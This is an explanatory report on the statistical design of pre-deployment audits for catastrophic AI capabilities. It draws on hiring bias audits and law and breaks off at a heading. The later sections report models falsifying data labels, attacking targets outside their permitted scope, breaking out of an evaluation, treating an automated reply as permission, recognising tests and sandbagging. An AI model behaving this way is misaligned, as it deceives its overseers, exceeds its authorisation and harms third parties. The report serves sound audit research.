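# Statistical design of pre-deployment audits for rare and catastrophic AI capabilities

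## How a bias audit works, and what a catastrophic-risk audit is asked to show

A pre-deployment audit is a structured test of an AI model before its release, meant to support or refute a stated claim about the model's risk. For a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time, the most important claims concern very rare and very severe harms, such as a biological weapon that someone could not have made without the model, or a cyberattack that takes down a power grid. Auditors have only a few years' practice with such claims, but about half a century's with bias audits, which check whether a hiring test works against women or members of a racial group. Employers now use bias audits on AI hiring tools too. We start with the bias audit because its arithmetic is short and it uses most of the statistical terms that a catastrophic-risk audit needs.

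Bias audits are based on the legal idea of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group and the employer has no adequate justification for it, even if nobody intended the result. The US Supreme Court read this idea into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. According to the history in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion critical of the doctrine, neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees.

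### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The standard calculation has four steps, which appear in *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), a set of official answers from five federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The auditor divides the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied to get the group's selection rate, then finds the group with the highest rate. The auditor then divides every other group's rate by that highest rate to get the impact ratio, and looks for ratios below 0.8.

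Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. That is below four-fifths, so the tool warrants a closer look. In the agencies' own example, the selection rates are 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian ratio is below four-fifths.

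The number 0.8 has no statistical derivation. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced it to California guidance from 1972 and found no official explanation for the choice. According to the only account they found, from the drafters' meeting, the drafters wanted a statistical test but gave it up because the state's enforcement consultants could not run one, and they chose 80% as a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%.

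The EEOC (1978) and three other federal agencies adopted the rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures as a way of sorting a large number of cases. Watkins and Chen cite an estimate from the time of up to 80,000 EEOC investigations a year. The agencies would generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for a disparity of this kind, and would generally not regard a higher rate as such evidence. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and could be due to chance.

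### The significance test

An impact ratio carries no information about how many people stand behind it, so courts and careful auditors put a significance test beside it. The test starts by assuming that the tool treats men and women alike, and works out how surprising the data would then be. On that assumption, the best estimate of the common selection rate is 100 out of 200, or 0.50. The gap between two groups of 100 would still vary by chance from one batch of applicants to the next, and the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

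√(0.50 × 0.50 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.0707.

The observed gap is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Dividing it by the standard error gives the z-score, 0.20 / 0.0707 ≈ 2.8. If the tool were unbiased, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one batch in 200.

Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* explains that courts often use two tests closely related to this calculation. The chi-squared test gives the same answer here because its statistic is the z-score squared, 8.0. Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes instead of approximating them, which suits small samples. The conventional significance cutoffs are 10%, 5% and 1%, and the 5% cutoff corresponds to a z-score of 1.96 in either direction.

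Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply, one from 100 applicants of each sex and the other from ten. Here they are with the example above and a much larger employer:

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
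| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.83 |

Three of these employers have the same impact ratio and fail the four-fifths rule, but only the disparity at the one that selected 60 men and 40 women is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the firm with ten applicants of each sex had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disadvantaging men instead. Raghavan and Kim call the disparity at the firm with 100 applicants of each sex clearly more meaningful, and it is, but its z-score is still below 1.96. The employer with 20,000 applicants passes the four-fifths rule easily but has the same z-score as the original example, because a gap of two percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance with that many applicants. The agencies allowed for this in 1979 by saying they would normally apply only the four-fifths rule, except where employers made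 large numbers of selections.

### Intervals, errors and power

A confidence interval is the range of true values that are plausible given the data. For the tool that passed 60 men and 40 women, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points for the gap and from about 0.50 to 0.89 for the impact ratio. Intervals built this way cover the true value in about 95% of audits. The interval for the ratio excludes 1, so equal treatment is hard to believe. But it includes 0.8, so an auditor would need more applicants to show that the tool's long-run ratio, and not just this batch's, is below four-fifths.

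A false positive is an audit that flags an even-handed tool. With a 5% cutoff, the significance test flags about one even-handed tool in 20. The four-fifths rule has no fixed false-positive rate. Suppose a tool passes half of all men and half of all women. With ten applicants of each sex, chance alone puts one sex's pass rate below four-fifths of the other's in 56% of batches. With 100 of each, this happens in about 11% of batches.

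A false negative is the opposite mistake, in which the audit passes a tool that does favour one group. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. If the tool's true long-run rates are 60% for men and 40% for women, the significance test detects the gap a little over 80% of the time with 100 applicants of each sex, and less than 15% of the time with ten of each. Power is also lower for smaller gaps. With 100 applicants of each sex, the test would detect a true gap of 55% against 50% only about 10% of the time.

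For a fixed number of applicants, lowering one error rate raises the other. An auditor who moves the cutoff from 5% to 1% will flag fewer even-handed tools, but the power to detect the 60–40 gap drops from a little over 80% to about 60%. With more applicants, the auditor could reduce both error rates.

### From a disparity to a legal finding

A bad impact ratio is only the start of the legal inquiry. A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three stages, and the burden of proof shifts between the parties.

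The complaining party first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Raghavan and Kim point out that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient at this stage, and that courts generally rely on more sophisticated tests. Lopsided workforce figures are not enough on their own either. The Office of Legal Counsel describes *Wards Cove* (1989), in which an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and its other staff mostly white. The Supreme Court held that the workers had to identify the specific hiring practice responsible.

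The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 placed the burden of persuasion on the employer, overriding the part of *Wards Cove* that had left it with the plaintiff. The usual evidence is a validation study, and the Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds. A criterion-related study shows that test scores predict job performance, a content study shows that the test resembles the work, and a construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the work well.

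An employer that justifies its practice can still lose at the third stage if the complaining party shows that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Suppose the screening tool scores a timed puzzle, and the employer proves that puzzle scores predict supervisors' later ratings. That would justify the ratio of 0.67. But suppose the applicants then show that a short work sample predicts the ratings just as well and would pass 52 men and 48 women, a ratio of 0.92. The applicants win if the employer refuses to switch to the work sample.

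### What New York City requires an auditor to calculate

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied adverse-impact analysis to hiring tools that use AI. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 went further by requiring the calculation regularly. An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year.

If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates the selection rate and the impact ratio for each category of people. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and the share of each category that scored above it, which the city's rules call the scoring rate. The impact ratio is a category's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median, the women's impact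 ratio is 0.82.

The auditor makes these calculations for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. In 1979, the federal agencies had told employers that they did not have to compare subgroups of that kind. The auditor also reports how many people the tool assessed whose category was unknown, and may leave a category with less than 2% of the data out of the ratios. The city set no minimum ratio and no significance test, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 can satisfy the audit requirement, provided the employer publishes the summary.

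### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely abandoned disparate-impact doctrine. Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, and the EEOC had already stopped by June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). On June 9 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues mainly that liability for unequal results, without regard to an employer's likely intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid those results. It points to New Haven's fire department, where white firefighters had done better than others on a promotion exam. The department could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or throw them out because of the racial disparity and deny promotions to the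 people who had earned them. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. Under its approach, any rational business purpose would justify a practice, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless shown to be arbitrary.

On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would rescind the interpretive parts of its version of the Guidelines, probably including the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) says final action was planned for November and the rule was to take effect in January 2027, but no report of publication had appeared by early December. The Department of Labor has rescinded its own version, for federal contractors, and the Office of Personnel Management has removed the Guidelines from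 the civil-service regulations. On October 28, the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to withdraw their 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, which Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) describes as the latest step in the retreat. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate-impact cases.

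The three stages remain in the statute, however, and the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes that an agency cannot repeal them. The Justice Department's opinion is an executive-branch position, not a court ruling. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026) predicts that the EEOC will keep issuing right-to-sue letters, which let complainants go to court, instead of pursuing such charges itself. Fourteen state attorneys general have affirmed that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable, and Illinois employment law will cover it more broadly from June 2027. An employer in late 2026 therefore faces little risk of federal enforcement over a low impact ratio, but private lawsuits and state law are still reasons to calculate the ratio.

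### The question for a frontier model

The auditor of a frontier model has to find out whether the model could materially help someone cause a catastrophe. For biological weapons, the auditor might ask whether the model could help a person with some laboratory training complete steps towards a dangerous pathogen that they could not complete with textbooks and a search engine. For cyberattacks, the auditor might ask whether the model could break into well-defended networks by itself or enable an attacker of modest skill to do so.

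These are questions about capability, meaning what a model can do with competent prompting and equipment, even if it usually doesn't. A model that refuses 999 dangerous requests in 1,000 may still have the capability. Some audits also have to estimate propensity, which is how often the model does something under given conditions. The biological question also involves uplift, which is how much more people achieve at a harmful task with the model than without it. The auditor compares the findings with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The developer then releases the model, releases it with more protection, or holds it back.

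A hiring tool's records contain the outcomes that a bias audit counts, such as 40 women who passed and 60 who did not. The auditor of an unreleased model has no comparable record of attacks, and the audit is meant to let people act before any occur. The auditor therefore measures substitutes, such as correct answers to laboratory troubleshooting questions, break-ins on a practice network, or volunteers' progress on a harmless task that requires similar skills.

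A false positive in this setting delays or burdens an acceptable model. A false negative is a false certification, in which the auditor passes an unacceptably dangerous model, and anyone harmed may have had no part in the decision. Low power is harder to notice here than in the hiring case, where anyone can see that ten applicants of each sex are too few. If the model fails every dangerous task the testers run, they have a clean result, meaning a test in which no harmful output or success appeared. A dangerous model could easily produce the same result if the testers ran too few tasks or prompted it too poorly to bring out the ability.

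## What carries over from bias audits and what does not

A bias audit relies on an outcome the auditor can count, a comparison group, a threshold for the ratio between groups, records of past decisions, subjects who don't react to the audit, and a starting assumption that nothing is wrong. Some of these carry over better than others when the harm is rare and severe and someone is trying to cause it.

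| Element | In a hiring audit | For a rare, severe harm that an adversary seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Countable outcome | Applicants who pass the screen | Usable, if the auditor fixes the prompts and the scoring rule |
| Comparison group | Applicants of another sex or race | Partly usable: an earlier model, or people working without the model |
| Ratio threshold | 0.8 | Fails |
| Past data | Earlier applicants | Mostly missing before release |
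| Passive subjects | Roughly true | False: attackers search for weaknesses, and the model may recognise a test |
| Null hypothesis of "no problem" | The tool is even-handed until data show otherwise | Unsafe: a weak test passes a dangerous model |

### Outcomes and comparison groups

An applicant either passes a hiring screen or doesn't, and that outcome is what the law is concerned with. The auditor of a frontier model can similarly count harmful outputs and calculate a harm rate, the share of trials that end in the harmful output. But Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that this rate depends on the test as well as the model. Changing how testers try to elicit the harm, how they score outputs, which threat they have in mind or how they sample can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Raghavan and Kim make much the same point about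 hiring tools, which can pass a parity test on New York applicants and fail it on applicants from Atlanta, or on New Yorkers a few years later.

A simple count also gives every event equal weight. That is tolerable when a bias audit counts rejections from the same job, but one working protocol for a pathogen matters more than thousands of rude or mildly dangerous answers. The auditor therefore needs a separate count for each kind of harm.

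Comparison is harder to carry over. A bias audit can compare men and women who apply for the same job, and the law is the reason to expect similar rates. A frontier model has no equivalent benchmark. The auditor can compare people who use the model with people who don't, or compare the model with an earlier one, but the earlier model may itself be too dangerous.

The bias auditor's habit of breaking results down by category carries over, in a stricter form. New York City lets auditors leave out a category with less than 2% of the data, but for catastrophic risks, a category that small may be the only one that matters. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) describes a system that fails in 15% of cases in a subgroup making up 1% of its use, and in 2% of cases elsewhere, against a limit of 5%. An audit of 400 cases, drawn in proportion to use, would certify the system 85% of the time, and an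 audit of 1,600 would do so almost every time. To certify the subgroup, the audit would need 31,200 cases, of which about 312 would come from the subgroup. An auditor who knows which subgroup to worry about can sample 312 cases from it directly. For biological weapons, the auditor would write prompts on that subject, since a general sample would contain very few.

### Why the ratio fails at low rates

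Suppose a new model produces six harmful outputs in 10,000 trials and its predecessor produces four. A lower harm rate is better, so the auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one. The result is 4/6 = 0.67, which is below 0.8, so the new model fails a four-fifths test.

Now suppose that the two models are identical. Each of the ten harmful outputs is then equally likely to have come from either model, so the split between them is like ten tosses of a fair coin. The chance that the new model produces six or more of the ten is

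(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.38.

With ten harmful outputs in total, any split other than five and five gives a ratio of 0.67 or lower, so the test would flag one of two identical models 75% of the time. The 95% confidence interval shows that the new model's true harm rate could be anywhere from about a third of its predecessor's to about seven times as high.

More trials would help, but the number required is very large. The usual approximation for the number of trials in each group is

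n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, and 7.85 corresponds to 80% power with a two-sided 5% cutoff.

| True rates | Trials needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 48% | about 270 |
| 4 and 8 in 10,000 | about 59,000 |
| 4 and 5 in 10,000 | about 706,000 |
| 1 and 2 in a million | about 23.5 million |

The selection rates of 60% and 48% are exactly at the four-fifths threshold, as are harm rates of five and four in 10,000. Detecting that ratio takes about 270 applicants per group for the selection rates and about 706,000 trials per model for the harm rates. The test's power depends on the number of harmful outputs, because harmless ones carry almost no information. To detect a doubling reliably, the auditor needs to see about 24 harmful outputs from the old model and 47 from the new one, however many trials that takes.

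Raghavan and Kim describe differences of a fixed size as easier to detect when rates are close to zero. For example, telling 0.1% from 5.1% takes about 160 people per group, while telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560. This helps little with rare harms, because a harm rate of four in 10,000 would have to rise about 126-fold to produce a gap of five percentage points.

If neither model produces a harmful output, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. If the old model produces none and the new one produces a single harmful output, the ratio is zero and the new model gets the worst possible score. If both models produce 40 harmful outputs in 10,000, the ratio is 1 and the new model passes, even if 40 is far more than anyone should accept. This last problem would remain even with unlimited trials.

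### A crude rule even for hiring

Watkins and Chen note that the ratio changes when the auditor counts the opposite outcome. If the new model produces six harmful outputs in 10,000 and the comparison model produces four, the ratio of harmless outputs is 9,994/9,996, or 0.9998, and the new model passes easily, though neither model has changed.

The same thing happens in hiring. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer fails with a ratio of 0.75 and the second passes with 0.81, although the gap between the groups is half a percentage point at the first and 17 points at the second. If the auditor compared rejection rates instead, the first employer would pass with a ratio of 0.99 and the second would fail with 0.37. Raghavan and Kim reasonably doubt that the first employer is the more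 serious threat to equal opportunity.

They also object that parity tests compare selections between groups without measuring whether the selections were any good. A tool that picks applicants at random will show no real disparity, but it is useless for choosing employees. The same objection applies to significance tests.

A number with these faults becomes more harmful when people treat it as the goal. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who remove data from a hiring model and rebuild it until it passes. Watkins and Chen found that six of the seven fairness-checking tools they examined suggested an 80% threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applied the threshold to other measures, such as false positive rates, though the federal agencies had never intended it for them. Watkins and Chen worry that firms will use a passing ratio as a certificate of compliance and skip the more expensive work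 of finding the cause of a disparity.

A single-number rule for frontier models would encourage the same behaviour. Suppose a regulator allowed the release of any model with fewer than one harmful output in 10,000. A developer could meet the limit by choosing milder prompts, scoring more leniently or training the model to refuse requests worded like those in the test. A model that failed to understand the prompts could also meet the limit. Raghavan and Kim conclude that passing a bias audit should not protect a firm from later inquiries, because such protection would give firms a reason to manipulate the audit. Their argument is at least as strong when the harm is catastrophic.

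### Missing records and active opponents

*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), from the California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, contrasts the "concrete, common risks" of decision tools built on historical data with frontier-model risks it describes as remote for now but possibly catastrophic. Common harms leave plenty of records, but the auditor of an unreleased model must choose which requests to test without seeing how people will use it.

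Hiring has a mild version of this problem. According to Raghavan and Kim, a developer who tests a tool before use has to guess who will apply, and can improve the tool's result by adding well-qualified women to the test data. *Conformance as a Distribution* measures how much a distorted guess can matter, using a simulated audit that draws test cases from a declared mixture of uses. The system's true failure rate was above the limit in 421 of 500 simulated worlds. The audit wrongly certified those systems 0.2% of the time when the declared mixture was honest, and 45.7% of the time when it was tilted and tilting carried no penalty. A developer should therefore not make the final decision on the prompt distribution, the population of inputs from which the auditor draws test prompts.

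An AI model may face attackers who deliberately look for its worst failures. Most job applicants don't do this with hiring tools, though they do sometimes game them. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes how the journalist Hilke Schellmann got high scores from a video-interview tool while reading an irrelevant Wikipedia entry aloud in German. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000, a person who asks once will almost certainly not get one, but an attacker who tries 10,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one. An attacker who learns from each refusal could need far fewer attempts.

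The model can react to the audit as well. In another simulation in *Conformance as a Distribution*, false certification rose with the probability that a system could tell the audit from ordinary use, and stayed flat when it couldn't. Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, agree to two precautions that a bias auditor has no reason to take. They agree to test with at least as much skill in elicitation (bringing out a model's full capability) as the relevant attackers have, and to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms.

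### Starting from "no problem"

The significance test starts from the assumption that a tool is unbiased, so a biased tool can pass if the auditor has too little data. Raghavan and Kim warn that firms could exploit this by testing on small datasets.

With the same starting point, a frontier model is more likely to pass if the testing is weak. Suppose a new model's harm rate is eight in 10,000 and its predecessor's is four. With 10,000 trials of each, the significance test detects the difference only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the auditor reports no significant difference, even though the new model causes harm twice as often. A hiring audit with low power also lets bad tools through, but rejected applicants can still sue and the employer can still change the tool. Those remedies can't undo a catastrophe, so the developer should have to show that the risk is acceptable.

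### What an auditor can reuse

The auditor of a frontier model can be as precise as New York City's rules without using their impact ratio. Before testing, the auditor should write down what counts as a harmful output, what counts as one trial, which prompts the test will use and what result would change the decision. Raghavan and Kim ask for similar disclosure in hiring because firms have so much freedom to choose the applicant pool, outcomes and thresholds.

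The federal agencies used the four-fifths rule to decide which employers to examine more closely, and a screen of this kind is still useful for AI audits. The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed one for general-purpose models that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks, though it says the available safety benchmarks are still in development. A screen for catastrophic risks has to tolerate many false alarms, because missing a danger could kill people, while a false alarm leads to some further testing. Auditors should end the inquiry after a model passes only if they know that the screen would have caught a dangerous one.

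That knowledge comes from validation, and here personnel psychology has a great deal to offer. The three kinds of study in the Uniform Guidelines have close counterparts:

- For content validity, the auditor asks experts whether the test tasks resemble the steps of a real attack. Questions about laboratory safety rules, for instance, would say little about whether a model can rescue a failed experiment.
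- For construct validity, the auditor checks that the test measures the ability itself. A model might have memorised the answers, or score badly because it refuses to answer.
- For criterion validity, the auditor checks that test scores predict the outcome that matters. With no catastrophes to compare scores with, the auditor has to settle for something closer to the real harm than a written test, such as break-ins on a realistic practice network.

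Criterion validity is the weakest of the three for frontier models. Employers share part of this problem because they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, but they do observe the people they hire. Kaur compares this to medicine, where a substitute measure such as a blood test supports claims about survival only if it predicts survival in the patients concerned. A benchmark score likewise needs evidence that it predicts the outcome of concern.

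Kaur also gives a simple way to check whether an auditor can learn anything from a red-team campaign, an organised attempt to make a model misbehave. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the model under test, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds, a failure does not change the odds. A developer that reports only the 90% success rate has not shown that its testers can tell a dangerous model from an acceptable one. To check this, the auditor needs to run the campaign on models whose status is known, much as a psychologist tries out a hiring test on employees whose performance is known.

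The search for a better alternative, the third stage of a disparate-impact case, is also worth reusing. Few plaintiffs win at that stage, according to Raghavan and Kim, but the legal pressure gives developers a reason to look. Similarly accurate models can differ widely in their disparities, so a search may find a better one. For a frontier model, the alternatives include stronger filters, restricted access to dangerous abilities, and a version trained without the most hazardous material. If a version with a biology filter serves ordinary users equally well and produces a tenth as many harmful outputs, releasing the unfiltered version is hard to defend, even if it meets the limit. Outsiders can't build these versions, so the developer must build them and the auditor must test them.

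### Comparing a model with one already judged safe

Although the ratio fails, there is a good case for comparing a new model with an older one. The auditor can give both models the same prompts and tools and score them the same way, so some errors cancel. If the scoring misses half of each model's harmful outputs, it halves both measured rates but does not affect the comparison between them. The older model may also have been in public use for months, which provides evidence that no pre-release test can. Kaur notes that developers already routinely compare results with earlier versions.

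The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives this comparison formal consequences. The relevant chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains. A model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" is exempt from independent external evaluation, and its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk report. To qualify, the model must meet three conditions:

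- The developer can foresee no materially different way for the model to cause a catastrophe.
- The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

The benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, so lower scores count in a model's favour. The developer may disregard a small increase in capability that doesn't materially raise the risk, but must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information about the reference model. The Code doesn't specify how large the increase can be or how wide the safety margin must be.

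Whether a model passes depends mostly on those margins. Two identical models will rarely get the same score, and each has about an even chance of coming out ahead on any benchmark. On ten independent benchmarks, the chance that the new model never scores higher is about one in 1,000, so the developer has to allow some margin. If each benchmark has 500 questions and the models disagree on 13% of them, an identical model needs a margin of nearly four percentage points per benchmark to have a 90% chance of passing all ten. With that margin, the audit would miss a real gain of four points on the most dangerous subject about half the time.

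The statistical tool for this is an equivalence test. The auditor chooses the largest acceptable difference, assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and declares the models equivalent only if the data rule out a difference of that size. A test with too few items then fails to establish equivalence, whereas an ordinary significance test would have found no difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this standard to claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. It flags the paper on GPTQ, a compression method, for using 1,838 test items when an equivalence test needed 2,010. That requirement assumes that the two models disagree on 13% of items. With the disagreement rates in the middle half of the comparisons behind that estimate, it ranges from 1,364 to 4,328 items. Harm rates require much larger tests. If two models both produce four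 harmful outputs in 10,000, an auditor would need more than 30,000 trials of each to rule out an increase of four per 10,000 in the new one.

Even a perfect equivalence test cannot show that a new model is safe if the reference model is not. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a model can serve as a reference without having passed the Code's full assessment if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, which is a weaker requirement than testing it. Newer reference models must have completed the full assessment. This requirement guards against drift, in which each model is slightly more dangerous than the last but every comparison shows only a small change. For example, five successive increases of 10% would raise a harm rate by 61%.

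Two models with the same harm rate can cause different amounts of harm. If a new model has the same rate as its predecessor but answers ten times as many requests, it will produce ten times as many harmful outputs.

Relative comparison therefore suits a cheaper or slightly modified version of a familiar model better than a model with new abilities. If a new model can plan a cyberattack that its predecessor couldn't attempt, the predecessor's safety record provides no evidence about the risk of that attack. The exemption then doesn't apply under the Code's first condition, so the developer must assess the new risk directly.

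## Stating the claim and the cost of being wrong

An auditor has to test a claim that some result would refute. "The model is safe" is not such a claim, because people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether it is true. Claims about catastrophic risks fall into four kinds, and good evidence for one kind can be almost worthless for another.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
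|---|---|---|
| Harm rate in ordinary use | With safeguards on, the model takes a severely harmful action in fewer than one in 10,000 typical coding tasks | A random sample of realistic tasks |
| Worst output under attack | A skilled team with two weeks cannot get a working protocol for a listed pathogen | Red-team campaigns, judged by their best result |
| Capability | With safeguards off and good tools, the model cannot take over a hardened company network by itself | The strongest available attempts to make it succeed |
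| Uplift | Biology graduates get no more than 1.5 times as far with the model as with a search engine | A controlled trial with people in both groups |

A harm rate is an average and the worst output is an extreme, so they need to be scored differently. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), uses both kinds of scoring. To estimate the model's ordinary behaviour, OpenAI replayed the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitoring model raised 34 flags for severe actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking. To test resistance to attack, OpenAI used automated attackers that adjusted their prompts after each answer, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt in the attacker's budget.

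A model's capability can also differ from the uplift it gives an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network with no planted way in. Its only instruction to the models was to take administrative control of the network's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. This is strong evidence of a capability. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the released versions, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

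Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, criticize red-team exercises for ending as soon as the model produces harmful content. Testers don't find out whether a person could use that content, and they rarely check what the same person could have done with a web search, so the exercises don't measure uplift.

### Why a low harm rate does not disprove a capability

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator quoted in the system card, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified no labels. An auditor who had seen only those 20,000 runs could reasonably report a very low rate of falsification under that prompt, but would be wrong to conclude that Astra couldn't falsify a label.

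The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence from an audit. It is the probability of a result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to zero is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability would reveal it in one ordinary request in 10,000, and a model without the ability never would. If 500 requests don't reveal the ability, the likelihood ratio is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, so the auditor has learned almost nothing about whether the model has it.

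A single success is far more informative. Kaur calculates that a harmful output which testers can reproduce, using a procedure with a false-positive probability of ε, has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε. If the procedure wrongly reports a success 1% of the time, that is 100. (The formula assumes that the procedure would almost always find the ability in a model that has it.)

### The same model can look rare or common

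On September 28, 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets without permission. The model worked on a difficult hacking exercise inside a simulation, with internet access apparently left on by accident. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

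Nobody would call 29.2% rare. But OpenAI's system card gives other figures from AISI's testing, and other tests of the same two models gave very different rates:

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, as reported on September 28 | Completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI, in the system card: instructions silent about the internet | Attack outside the permitted scope | not given | 60 of 499 (12.0%) |
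| AISI, in the system card: instructions rule out the internet more explicitly | Attack outside the permitted scope | not given | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| OpenAI's difficult or impossible tasks | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks | Flag for a severe action | 0.135% | 0.063% |

A change in the instructions cut Astra's rate by a factor of 30. The gap between 12.0% and 29.2% may come from a different version of the test or different scoring. The 48% and 0% come from OpenAI's launch announcement, and they put the two models in the opposite order from AISI's results. OpenAI based that test on an incident in July, when its agents broke out of an evaluation and into the software platform Hugging Face. A developer will naturally work hardest on a failure it has already had, so a good result on a test of that failure may not extend to other failures.

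The rate also depends on how strictly the scoring defines permission. Before attacking, Astra often sent a request for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI regards Astra's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results, since thinking that nothing was real may have made the model attack more readily. But AISI found similar behaviour outside simulations in an earlier evaluation with live internet access, where agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

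A claim about a rate therefore has to specify the instructions, the tools, the state of the safeguards and the scoring rule. For example, "GPT-6 Astra rarely attacks out-of-scope targets" is true under the conditions in one row of the table but false under those in another.

### From the wording of a threshold to a number

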